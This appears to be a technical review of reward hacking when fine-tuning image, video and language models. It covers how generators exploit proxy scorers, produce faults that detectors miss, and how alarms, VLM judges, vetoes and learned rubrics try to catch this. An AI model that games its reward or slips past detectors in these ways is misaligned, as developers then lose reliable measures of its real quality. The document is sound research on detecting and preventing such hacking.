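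The auditor should also test the scorers with altered clips whose correct ranking is known. The ladder covers slowing and freezing, and jittered copies cover false motion. Shuffled segments test whether a scorer responds to the order of events, but only in clips with enough motion for the order to matter. For each kind of change, the auditor reports how often the scorer rates the original higher, which should be well above 50% of the time. A scorer that fails can still measure sharpness or agreement with the prompt, but a rise in its score does not show whether motion survived.

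This test should also include clips that are slowed smoothly, because a check that only looks for duplicate frames would miss them. Li, Gao and colleagues made clips that run at a fifth of the original speed, blending neighbouring frames so that no frame repeats exactly. DINO consistency gave these clips the higher score in 97.5% of cases.

One test before training is not enough. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2025) identifies two recurring failures in this kind of training: generators find shortcuts in composite rewards, and rewards become worse at distinguishing between outputs as training continues. The auditor can therefore repeat the test with clips from later checkpoints. Measuring optical flow throughout a short tuning run on the actual generator shows whether training exploits a weakness that the altered clips revealed.

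Human raters should answer separate questions about motion and appearance, and the appearance question works better with still frames. Li, He and colleagues made copies of generated clips that kept some frames and regenerated the movement between them. When raters judged the visual quality of the playing videos, they preferred the original in 17 of 20 decided pairs, but when they judged single frames, they preferred the original in none of 17 pairs. The copies' unnatural movement had lowered raters' opinion of the picture quality, even though the frames looked equally good.

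To assess motion, raters can watch each clip separately and say whether it is too slow, normal, or too fast or jittery, and whether the requested action is completed. This may also make their answers more consistent. When five annotators labelled videos for *SoliReward*, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.49 when they passed or failed single clips and 0.35 when they compared two clips, although they were not judging pace. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in slow clips as small as the one in the *PhyMotion* study, from 3% to 8%, raters would need to judge about 325 clips from each model.

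## Flagging suspect samples by disagreement during training

Auditing a generator during training lets a developer act before reward hacking gets worse. A run-level alarm goes off when the proxy score keeps rising while held-out scores fall, and the developer then stops training or returns to an earlier checkpoint. A sample-level flag marks an image whose proxy score is suspiciously high compared with its other scores, and the training software can treat that image differently while the run continues. These flags don't reliably show whether the whole run is being hacked, because a healthy run can contain a few suspicious images, and in a badly hacked run every image may share the same fault so that none stands out.

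### How GARDO flags an image

He and colleagues use a sample-level flag in GARDO to decide which images receive the KL penalty. They argue that the penalty slows learning wherever it applies, and that only images with misleading proxy scores need it. To find those images, the software also grades each one with two auxiliary scorers, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. For each of the three scorers it calculates a win rate w, which is the number of other images in the batch that the image beats, divided by the batch size. The gap is

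U = w_proxy − (w_aesthetic + w_ImageReward) / 2

and the KL penalty applies to roughly the 10% of images with the largest gaps.

Suppose one image in a batch of ten beats nine others on the proxy but only two on the aesthetic score and one on ImageReward. Its gap is 0.9 − (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.75, so it will probably receive the penalty. Another image has win rates of 0.8 on the proxy and 0.7 and 0.8 on the auxiliaries. Its gap is 0.05, so training can reinforce it without a penalty. Using ranks avoids comparing scores in different units, such as a text accuracy between 0 and 1 and an aesthetic score of about 5.

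In the paper's pseudocode, the cutoff applies within each prompt's group of 24 images, so 10% means two or three images. During training, this share grows by a tenth when the batch's average gap is higher than any in the last 20 epochs, and shrinks by a tenth when the average is lower than any in that period. He et al. report that the share stayed around 10%.

The auxiliaries affect only which images are penalized, not the reward. When He and colleagues instead trained on a weighted sum of text accuracy (0.8) and the two auxiliary scores (0.1 each), text accuracy rose more slowly.

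The penalty also differs from the usual one in pulling the generator towards a recent copy of itself rather than the base model. GARDO replaces the reference model with the current generator whenever the divergence passes a threshold, and after 100 gradient steps at the latest. If the generator has already learned a fault when the reference is replaced, the penalty no longer discourages that fault.

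### What a large gap means

A large gap means that the scorers disagree, which can happen without hacking. If all three ranked a large batch independently, about 8% of images would have a gap above 0.5 by chance, and about 1% would have one above 0.75.

Good images can also have large gaps. Suppose the prompt asks for a street sign, and one image shows a plain sign with perfect lettering. It might beat 90% of the group on text accuracy but only 10% on the aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward, for a gap of 0.7. The penalty would then discourage an image that does what the prompt asks.

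The flag can catch only faults that lower the auxiliary scores. In Hong and colleagues' test on artifact pairs, the aesthetic predictor did worse than chance and ImageReward reached only 68% accuracy. A colourful picture of a bent racket can rank highly on all three scores, leaving a gap near zero, so the picture goes unflagged. The risk is greater when an auxiliary resembles the proxy. He and colleagues also tested GARDO on Flux.1-dev with HPSv2 as the proxy. HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor both build on CLIP, so they may overrate the same images.

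Ranking images only against one another can also miss a flaw that all of them share. Without ties, any scorer's win rates in a batch of ten average 0.45, so the gaps between scorers' win rates average zero. If tuning blurs the background of every image, all the auxiliary scores may fall, but the average gap stays at zero and the gate penalizes the same share of images.

Only ties can change the average gap. On a bounded reward such as text accuracy, many images eventually tie at the maximum, which lowers their proxy win rates and pushes the average gap below zero. If GARDO's code follows the published formula, the rule that adjusts the penalized share therefore responds to ties rather than to how suspicious the batch is. It would tend to penalize fewer images as the proxy approaches its limit, when hacking may be at its worst. So neither the average gap nor the penalized share can serve as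 an alarm for the whole run.

### GARDO's results

PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv3 give a cleaner test than the other two "unseen" metrics, the aesthetic score and ImageReward, because the gate uses those two. The text-reading runs in the table lasted 600 steps and the GenEval runs 2,000.

| Model | Task score | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (GenEval) | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 |
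| Text reading, GARDO without diversity bonus | 0.91 | 22.41 | 28.7 | 9.22 |
| Text reading, full GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 28.7 | 9.75 |
| GenEval, GARDO without diversity bonus | 0.95 | 22.1 | 28.6 | 8.61 |
| GenEval, full GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 9.27 |

On text reading, the full method kept all three scores at or slightly above the base model's level. On GenEval, CLIPScore rose, but PickScore and HPSv3 fell. Plain GRPO did much more damage, with an HPSv3 score of 6.73, but these drops still don't support the claim that GARDO prevents hacking altogether. HPSv3 probably deserves the most weight, because PickScore and CLIPScore build on CLIP, as does one of the auxiliaries.

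These results do not show how much the flag contributes. The diversity bonus, which does not depend on the flag, accounts for about a quarter of GARDO's HPSv3 advantage over plain GRPO on GenEval and about a third on text reading. The version without the bonus still uses the flag and also regularly replaces the reference model, so it does not isolate the flag's effect. A useful control would penalize a random 10% of images. If it did as well as GARDO, the benefit would come from penalizing few images rather than from choosing the right ones.

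He et al. also did not have people label the flagged images, so the share that were actually hacked is unknown. They show examples with high proxy scores and very low scores on other metrics, but the gate selects images for almost exactly that pattern, so the examples are not independent evidence of hacking.

The evidence for GARDO as a whole is stronger with DiffusionNFT, the other training algorithm in the study. With a KL penalty on every image, the generator scored 0.90 on GenEval and 10.04 on HPSv3 after 1,200 steps. With GARDO, it scored 0.95 and 12.17 after 400 steps. Since GARDO was ahead on both the proxy (GenEval) and the held-out score (HPSv3), slower learning can't explain its better image quality.

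### Reserved scores as a run-level alarm

A developer can detect a fault that spreads to every image only by comparing the current generator with an earlier one. The simplest check tracks held-out scores on fixed prompts and seeds. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* includes an example of what this check would have to detect. The researchers tuned a generator on a CLIP score alone and tracked three other scores: ICT, which they treat as a measure of agreement with the prompt, and HPS and HP, which predict human preference. The table gives the change from the original model.

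| Score | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (training reward) | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 0.00% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

An alarm set to go off when HPS falls by more than 1% would have triggered at step 300, after 90% of the CLIP gain, while one based on ICT would never have triggered. The figures do not show when people would have started to prefer the original model, so it is unclear whether step 300 was early or late.

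The threshold also has to exceed the measurement noise. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a healthy run with 20 checks has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces that chance to about 4%, but lets training continue for another interval before anyone acts. Comparing each score with the highest one so far makes false alarms more likely, because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually an overestimate.

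Averages can also hide changes in individual images, so the same paper compares each tuned image with the baseline generator's image for the same prompt. Its joint domination rate is the share of images that improve on every score, and its joint collapse rate is the share that get worse on every score. After tuning on HPS alone, 88.3% of images had a higher HPS score, but only 8.0% improved on all four scores. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, 6.25% of images would improve on all four.

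The joint collapse rate is less useful for detecting hacking when the proxy is one of the scores. A hacked image usually has a higher proxy score, so it usually doesn't count as collapsed, however bad it looks. This may be why the collapse rate was only 3.1% in the HPS run, compared with 9.1% in the CLIP run. A more direct check would be to count the images whose proxy score rises while every reserved score falls. This would also detect a fault shared by the whole batch, if the fault lowers the reserved scores.

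### Early stopping in practice

Developers have often stopped training without using a reserved score. For rewards that don't depend on the prompt, such as an aesthetic score, the AlignProp paper, *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023), describes stopping at the seventh epoch. A fixed stopping point works only if hacking starts at about the same time in later runs. *SimHack* (2026), a study of language models trained on coding tasks, found that the onset depends on the model's initial tendency to hack, the training settings, and chance. Sampling more answers per prompt, for example, made hacking start sooner. If the same holds for images, changing GRPO's group size, the number of samples per prompt, could make an old stopping point unsafe.

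*Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) selects a checkpoint using the training reward itself. It counts how many of the tuned model's images score higher than the base model's and picks the earliest checkpoint where this count peaks. This limits how far training pushes the score, because the count cannot rise once every image outscores its base-model counterpart. But a hacked image with a high score still counts as a success.

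*DiT-Air* (2025) tuned on HPSv2, found that it occasionally gave poor images very high scores, and introduced early stopping. Liang and colleagues recommend early stopping even for generators trained on several rewards. In their experiments, adding HPS to GenEval delayed hacking, but shortcuts could still dominate if training lasted long enough.

Using a held-out evaluator's score to decide when to stop training is more defensible than any of these rules, as long as the developer keeps other evaluators for the final audit.

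### A VLM judge as the alarm

The optimal-transport paper also uses an automatic check for collapse during training. Its method, PG-OT, starts with four rewards (CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP). The researchers collected images from early, mild collapse under each reward and had a VLM summarize the signs. During training, GPT-4o checks generated images at fixed intervals. If it detects mild collapse, the system removes the responsible reward and returns to an earlier checkpoint. The researchers try to detect collapse early because they consider a run difficult to recover once the signs are obvious.

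On 200 samples that human experts had labeled, GPT-4o agreed with the experts 90.5% of the time, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking 87.5% and GLM-4.5V 84.0%. These figures combine missed collapses with false alarms, so a developer can't tell from them how many of GPT-4o's 19 errors were healthy images that it called collapsed.

Even a small error rate can hide the start of hacking. Suppose a judge is wrong 9.5% of the time on both healthy and hacked images. It would flag 9.5% of images from a healthy generator and 11.1% from a generator with 2% of its images hacked, and most of the latter flags would be false alarms. The developer would need about 5,500 images from each generator to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 20% of images were hacked, the judge would flag about 26%, and fewer than 100 images from each generator would be enough. The judge is therefore much better at detecting widespread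 hacking than the first few hacked images.

An ablation gives some evidence that acting on the alarm helps. The share of images that improved on all four scores rose from 7.4% without the alarm to 14.9% with it, and the share that got worse on all four fell from 7.2% to 4.3%. The alarm led to the removal of the CLIP and HPS rewards, but a developer could have dropped both without it, because they had predicted human preferences least accurately before training (60% and 73%, compared with about 88% for ICT and HP). A run that used only ICT and HP from the start, with no alarm, would help show how much the monitoring added.

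Such a judge depends on examples of earlier collapses, so it may miss unfamiliar faults. Ban and colleagues instead write a separate check for each known failure.

### Signals from inside the reward model

A reward model's internal features may reveal a change that its final score hides. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, developed such a detector for language models. They train the reward model to keep information that predicts human preference and discard other information about the text. The result is a compact feature vector z for each answer. They then measure how unusual an answer is compared with those the language model gave before reinforcement learning:

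D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the earlier answers' features. This squared Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the earlier answers varied little. With two uncorrelated features, an answer that lies 3 standard deviations from the mean on one and 1 on the other has D² = 10. If the features follow a normal distribution, 0.7% of the earlier answers would lie at least that far out.

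Miao and colleagues flag an answer if this probability is below a threshold such as 1%. They measure the severity of hacking by the share of answers flagged, and propose using it for early stopping. Unlike GARDO's gate, which always flags a set share of each group, this measure can rise as a run deteriorates. It also has a baseline, because a 1% threshold should flag about 1% of the original model's answers. If the features aren't normally distributed, a developer can measure the baseline directly on a second sample from the original model.

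In experiments with 4 language models and 15 datasets, hacked answers consistently appeared as outliers. GPT-4 identified which answers were hacked, so the finding depends partly on another model's judgement.

The method could be extended to images by calculating μ and Σ from the base generator's outputs, but like other measures of drift, it would also respond to intended changes. It also requires the reward model's features to reflect the fault, and they may do so only in severe cases. In Li, Gao and colleagues' video study, such features reliably distinguished the original clips from frozen ones but not from partly slowed ones.

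### Testing an alarm

To validate an alarm, researchers need runs in which people have labeled when hacking began and healthy runs to measure the false-alarm rate. They also need the lead time, which is how long before the labeled onset the alarm goes off. None of the image or video studies above reports all three in its main results. PG-OT comes closest, but its reported accuracy is for individual samples.

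The most detailed template for such a test comes from work on language models. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately induced hacking by adding a known bias to the reward. For example, an answer that praised itself received a bonus of 0.5 on top of a judge model's ordinary score. They recorded the score with and without the bonus, so they could see when training began to exploit it. Hacking emerged in six of eight runs.

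The paper defined the onset as the step where both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the rewarded feature passed set thresholds. It repeated the calculation with 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result. The onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. The 12 results differed by only 4 steps in one run but by 142 in another, so giving a single step can be misleadingly precise. Five authors also labeled how visible the feature was in 120 answers, without knowing when in training each had appeared. Pairs of raters agreed on 85% of labels. This supports the judgement that the feature was visible, but the thresholds alone determined the onset.

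Detectors then had to find the onset from the training logs, without access to the unbiased score. The best one, an AI agent that could choose which steps to compare and run its own calculations, estimated the onset with an average error of 20 steps. A simpler monitor, which examined 16 evenly spaced steps separately, detected hacking in only three of the six runs, and giving it the proxy scores did not increase that number. Comparing outputs over time may therefore matter more than inspecting each step carefully.

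However, this test does not measure how the detectors would perform as live alarms. Hacking emerged in all six runs in the comparison, so the test cannot be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. The two runs where hacking never emerged could have served as controls. The detectors could also read the complete log, including what happened after the onset. In one run, a coding assistant placed the onset at step 158, 302 steps before the reference onset at step 460. In live use, a warning that early would more likely be a false alarm than a successful early detection.

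Researchers could use the same design for images by adding a bonus for a known feature, such as extreme saturation, to an ordinary reward. They would also need some runs without the bonus, because real rewards have several flaws at once, and these may be less obvious than one added on purpose.

For those runs, people could label the onset by comparing saved checkpoints with the base model. If quality falls below the base model's level only once, a binary search over 16 checkpoints needs about four comparisons. At 190 decisive votes per comparison, enough to detect a 60% preference, each run needs 760 votes. Votes will be close to even near the crossing point, so the label should be a range of training steps. Reserved scores can peak well before the generator becomes worse than its base model, so an alarm that detects the peak could give useful early warning.

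The number of runs matters as much as the quality of the labels. *SimHack* collected 325 runs, using about 9,000 GPU-hours, and predicted the onset of detectable hacking with a median error of 11.3%, or about 34 steps for an onset at step 300. Image training by He and colleagues takes about 49 seconds per gradient step on eight GPUs, so a 600-step run uses about 65 GPU-hours. Twenty hacked and twenty healthy runs would take about 2,600 GPU-hours, and researchers would have to set the alarm's threshold on other runs. Even if none of the twenty healthy runs triggered the alarm, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%.

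## Detectors written for known failures

A general judge, such as the one that checks for collapse in PG-OT, has to recognize many kinds of damage, whereas a narrower detector checks for one failure that someone has already seen. Ban and colleagues used the narrower approach on FLUX.2-dev. They tuned a first model, examined its faulty images, wrote a question for each recurring fault, and trained a second model with those questions in the reward. They then averaged the two models' weight changes to make a third model.

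### From 205 failures to two questions

The first model already had several safeguards. Its reward combined a preference score with the two checklists, one for requested content (faithfulness) and one for unwanted additions (constraint). In the two runs without checklists, the reward kept rising, but quality curves in the paper's appendix show that the PickScore run was already losing to the base model at the first of five checkpoints. The run on the Arena reward model never won more than 50.7% of comparisons. Gemini-3.5-flash judged quality in these curves, so they show the reward diverging from another model's judgement and are not direct evidence that it diverged from people's.

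Ban and colleagues audited 205 failure cases from the first model's best checkpoint and found two recurring hacks. The model added garbled text that nobody had requested, such as strings of letters on a napkin, and it drifted towards photorealism. When a prompt asked for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow, the base model kept the style, but the tuned model produced something closer to a photograph.

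The paper does not explain how the 205 cases were chosen. Gemini recorded 204 clear losses for the same model on the 1,000 validation prompts, so the audit probably started from those. If so, it covered only images that Gemini had scored as clear losses, and the detectors were later scored on some of the same prompts used to develop them.

### Checks on one image and checks against the base model

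Garbled text is visible in a single image, so the first detector uses a VLM to check whether each training image is "free of garbled, misspelled, or meaningless rendered text" and of text repeated by accident. This check goes beyond the fault it was written for by covering misspellings in text that the prompt requested, but it misses neatly lettered signs that the prompt didn't request. Invented names are likely to cause false alarms. For example, one of the paper's example prompts asks for a logo with the channel name "MaurzTV", which a VLM could mistake for gibberish even when the lettering is correct.

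Excessive photorealism is harder to judge from one image because it's a matter of degree. The second detector therefore gives the VLM two images for the same prompt, one from the tuned model and one from the base model, and the VLM picks the more photorealistic one. It can also answer "same", and it judges each pair in both orders. These precautions matter most at the start of training, when the two models are still identical and, without a "same" option, about half the images would count as more photorealistic by chance.

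This kind of comparison measures drift in one chosen direction, so it can't catch a fault that the base model shares. If the base model also produces a photograph when prompted for a cartoon, an equally photographic image from the tuned model passes.

The comparison also only makes sense for some prompts, because more realism is welcome when the user asks for a photograph. Before training, Gemini-3.1-pro labels each prompt by whether the failure would conflict with the user's request. The drift detector is active only if the prompt specifies a non-photographic style. GARDO's gate instead selects images by comparing their scores and doesn't require a named failure.

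A similar gate activates the constraint checklist only for prompts that leave little room for additions. Two of the researchers labeled 400 prompts by hand and agreed with the classifier on 89.5% of them. They disagreed with 20 of its 120 "strict" labels. They did not report a similar check of the labels that activate the drift detector.

### How a verdict enters the reward

A generator rewarded for passing a detector can do so in unhelpful ways. It might leave out all lettering, even on a street where shop signs belong, or make illustrations flatter than the prompt requires.

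Ban and colleagues use the verdict as a veto instead. They first standardize the preference score by subtracting the average of the training batch and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives z. If an active detector finds a fault, v = 1, and otherwise v = 0. The preference reward is then

z̄ = z − v · max(z, 0).

An image that passes the check with z = 1.5 keeps that score, while a flagged image with the same score gets 0. A flagged image with z = −0.8 stays at −0.8. Passing the check never raises the score. The checklist rewards are then added to z̄ with equal weight, whether or not a detector flagged the image.

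Even with the veto, a generator can increase its reward by evading the detector. Suppose a clean image has a preference score of 0.3, and an image with garbled text scores 1.5. If the detector catches such images with probability q, their average reward is 1.5 · (1 − q), which is higher than 0.3 whenever q is below 80%. Garbled lettering too small or faint for the VLM to detect still receives the full reward.

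The veto also does nothing to scores below the batch average. Because the batch contains images for 48 different prompts, every image for some prompts may fall below it. If a garbled image gets −0.2 and a clean one −0.8, the veto changes neither score, and the garbled image still gets the higher preference reward. *CARE* (2026), a method for language models, uses a harsher veto that multiplies the entire reward by zero if an answer breaks any anti-hacking rule. As long as rewards can't be negative, an answer that breaks a rule can't outscore a clean one, but a good answer flagged by mistake also gets no reward.

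### What the detectors changed

The table shows how often each version of FLUX.2-dev beat the base model on the 1,000 validation prompts. "Arena" and "PickScore" are the preference rewards used in training.

| Training recipe | Gemini, Arena | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward only | 50.7% | 46.1% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| Preference reward and faithfulness checklist | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
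| Both checklists (first model) | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |
| Both checklists, detectors as veto | 63.5% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| Both checklists, detectors as added reward | 52.6% | 41.9% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| Both checklists, veto on every prompt | 55.9% | 57.0% | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| Average of first and veto models | 66.0% | 62.6% | 57.2% | 62.3% |

The veto clearly did better than the added reward. With the Arena reward model and Gemini as the judge, the veto model's win rate was 63.5% and the added-reward model's was 52.6%, and the 95% intervals are far apart. The veto also did better with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and the gap was even wider with PickScore. On 791 prompts from a public benchmark, the veto model won 56.3% of comparisons and the added-reward model won 46.7%.

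The reason is less certain, because the two versions may also have differed in strength. If Ban and colleagues standardized the added reward like the others, its effect depends on how rare the failure is. When 95% of images pass, a pass is worth about +0.23 and a failure about −4.4. When 99% pass, a failure is worth about −9.9. A single garbled word or a false alarm could then outweigh everything else in the image. A run with a much smaller weight on the added reward would help show whether its form or its strength caused the damage.

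Restricting the veto to relevant prompts also helped with the Arena reward model, raising the win rate by about 7.5 points with Gemini as the judge and 6.7 with GPT-5.4. With PickScore, it made almost no difference with Gemini as the judge. The paper's text gives the Arena gains as 10.9 and 9.4 points, but those are the differences between the veto and the added reward.

None of this shows that the detectors improved the model. With Gemini as judge, the win rate was 64.2% for the first model and 63.5% for the veto model. With GPT-5.4, the rates were 56.1% and 56.7%. Both differences are well within the margin of error. With PickScore, the first model did slightly better under both judges. On the public benchmark, the two models tied at 56.3%. Most of the improvement over preference-only training came from the two checklists, which cover broad classes of error.

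The effect may have been small partly because the detectors overlapped with the existing checklists. For strict prompts that name a style, the constraint checklist already includes a question about whether the image has kept that style. In both published examples that question mentions photorealistic drift, so a drift detector may have repeated the same signal.

The veto changed which prompts the model handled well. The first model had 204 clear losses and the veto model had 234, but only 92 prompts were clear losses for both. Clean text rendering accounted for 9% of the veto model's wins and 3% of the first model's, as expected if the text detector works. The style wins are harder to reconcile with the drift detector, because Ban and colleagues list style as a strength of the first model.

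These shares are indirect evidence. A direct test would count garbled text and photorealistic drift in both models' images, but the paper doesn't report either count or how often the detectors are right. The validation set would have been large enough for this comparison, since about 590 images from each model give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a failure's rate from 5% to 2%.

### Training judge, selection judge, second judge and voters

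Four different evaluators had a part in this work, and their verdicts support different conclusions.

| Evaluator | What it did | Connection to training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Answered the checklist and detector questions | Supplied the reward, and is also the network behind the Arena reward model |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | Compared tuned models with the base model and selected checkpoints | Supplied no reward, but filtered the training prompts and decided which checkpoint counted |
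| GPT-5.4 | Compared the selected checkpoints with the base model | None reported |
| Arena voters | Compared finished models blind | Earlier votes from the same platform trained the Arena reward model |

Qwen's verdicts can show whether the generator learned to pass Qwen's checks, but not whether the faults disappeared. Among the automatic judges, GPT-5.4 is the most independent, because Gemini was also used to choose the checkpoints.

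The voters are the only people among the four. On Arena's live leaderboard, the base model scored 1132.8, the first tuned model 1190.3 and the averaged model 1202.1. On the leaderboard's Elo-type scale, the first tuned model's 57.5-point gain corresponds to winning about 58% of votes against the base model. The published intervals are about ±13 points for the averaged model and ±14 for the base model, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gain of that size.

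If the true reward is what Arena voters prefer, the first model had not hacked its reward under the formal definition, because people preferred it to the original on average. It had still learned to exploit the preference model on some prompts, with failures such as the garbled napkin and the lost storybook style.

The last step, from the first model to the averaged one, adds only 11.8 points. If the first model's interval is about as wide as the averaged model's, the difference has a margin of error of about ±18 points. A lead of 11.8 points means winning 51.7% of votes, and detecting it reliably would take about 6,800 direct comparisons. The tested models probably received far fewer. On Arena's (2026) April leaderboard for photorealistic and cinematic images, a model with 3,188 votes had an interval of ±10.

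Even a confirmed gain would not show that the detectors had caused it. The veto model was never tested in live voting, and averaging two separately trained models can help regardless of the rewards used to train them. Ban and colleagues also tested an average of two checkpoints from the veto run. It won 64.4% of comparisons judged by the Arena reward model, against 66.0% for the average of models from the two recipes. But checkpoints from one run resemble each other more than models from separate runs do. A better control would average two copies of the first model trained with different random seeds.

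The evidence also comes from only one generator. When Ban and colleagues applied the first-stage recipe to Ideogram-4, they saw no clear hacks, so they wrote no detectors for it.

### Failures that the audit does not name

A detector can find only the fault described in its question, and the audit used to identify faults may miss some. An auditor would probably need to see a failure at least three times to recognize a pattern. A failure that causes 1% of a model's losses has about a one-in-three chance of appearing that often in a sample of 205 losses. An auditor who inspects failed images one at a time also can't tell that a model keeps drawing the same face.

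When a checklist leaves something out, a model can do better on the checklist while its answers get worse in other ways. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which a judge using a checklist preferred the tuned language model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the base model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the checklist's weight was on things an answer should include. The tuned model covered more of them, but its answers became less concise and less accurate.

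The constraint checklist is meant to cover some of these gaps in images. For strict prompts, it always includes a general question about whether the image contains prominent objects or decoration that the prompt did not request, which can catch an unwanted object that no one has seen before. However, when the checklist was applied to every prompt, it penalized legitimate details. In one published example, it reduced the background to a flat white field.

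### Rules learned from human votes

Checklist items can also be extracted from human preferences. *AutoRubric-T2I* learns one list of rules for all prompts from 256 image pairs with human votes, whereas *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) creates a separate checklist for each prompt, which mainly covers what the prompt states.

The procedure begins by showing Gemini-3-Flash each pair and asking why people preferred the winning image. Gemini turns its explanations into general rules. A VLM then estimates the probability sⱼ that an image satisfies rule j, and the image's score is the weighted sum Σ wⱼsⱼ. To choose the weights, the method minimizes

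λ · Σⱼ |wⱼ| − Σᵢ log σ(Σⱼ wⱼΔsᵢⱼ),

where Δsᵢⱼ is the preferred image's score on rule j minus the other image's score in pair i. The second term rewards weights that reproduce the votes, and the first pushes the weights of redundant rules to zero. The method keeps up to 20 rules with positive weights. It then finds pairs that the current list ranks wrongly, asks Gemini what the rules missed, and repeats the process for ten rounds.

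With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the learned rules agreed with human preferences on 62.5% of pairs in a benchmark not used to learn them. HPSv3, trained on far more votes, agreed on 59.4%. The rules also worked better as a reward for SD3.5-M. Training with them raised the model's score on short prompts from UniGenBench++, a test of prompt following, from 61.0 to 62.7, while training on HPSv3 lowered it to 58.8.

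Thirty raters then chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. They picked the one from the rule-trained model 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. One of the four images came from the untuned base model, but its share is not reported. The published interval of about ±4 points treats all 600 choices as independent, so it understates the uncertainty from using only 20 prompts.

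One of the learned lists contains a rule against watermarks and garbled text, which Ban and colleagues discovered only through their audit. But that rule has a weight of 0.55 in a list whose weights add up to 11.7, so breaking it lowers the score by at most about 5% of the maximum. Detailed textures, with a weight of 2.03, can more than make up for that loss, which they could not do if the rule were a veto.

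Some learned rules could encourage the faults that Ban and colleagues tried to suppress. A list learned from PickScore's votes favours "high-end editorial or cinematic production value". Another puts composition and atmosphere ahead of correct text and object counts when the image looks much better overall. Rules learned from votes reflect the voters' tastes, including some that a generator can exploit. The rules may also miss faults that become common only after tuning, because the 256 pairs were chosen before tuning began.

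However, developers can read these rules, unlike the weights of a preference network, so they can spot the one about cinematic production value and remove it before training. The separate scores also help diagnose failures. In one example, the prompt asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, and a model tuned on HPSv3 added a person the prompt hadn't mentioned. HPSv3 gave the image a high score. The learned rules scored it high on visual quality but lower on prompt details and structure. The rules were a held-out evaluator for that model because it had not been trained on them.

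### After a detector joins the reward

A detector loses this independence once its output affects training, as happened when ArtifactReward was added to the reward. Training can then lower the number of flagged images either by removing the fault or by leading the generator to produce versions of it that the detector misses, and the detector's count can't show which has happened.

Suppose 10% of a model's images contain garbled text and the detector catches four-fifths of them, for a detected rate of 8%. After training with the veto, the detected rate falls to 1%, but the share of images with garbled text that the detector misses rises from 2% to 6%. The true rate has therefore fallen only from 10% to 7%.

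Changing a checklist's criteria can make it harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains language models with a random subset of the criteria at each step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training. Neither method makes the training criteria suitable for the final audit.

A developer needs a second version of each detector that has different wording, runs on a different VLM, and is never used in training. People should also check a random sample of the images that the training detector passed.

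The second model then needs its own audit, because suppressing two hacks may have led to others. Ban and colleagues describe only one round of their cycle. Of the veto model's 234 clear losses, 142 were on prompts where the first model did not clearly lose, so those prompts would be a good place to look for new faults.
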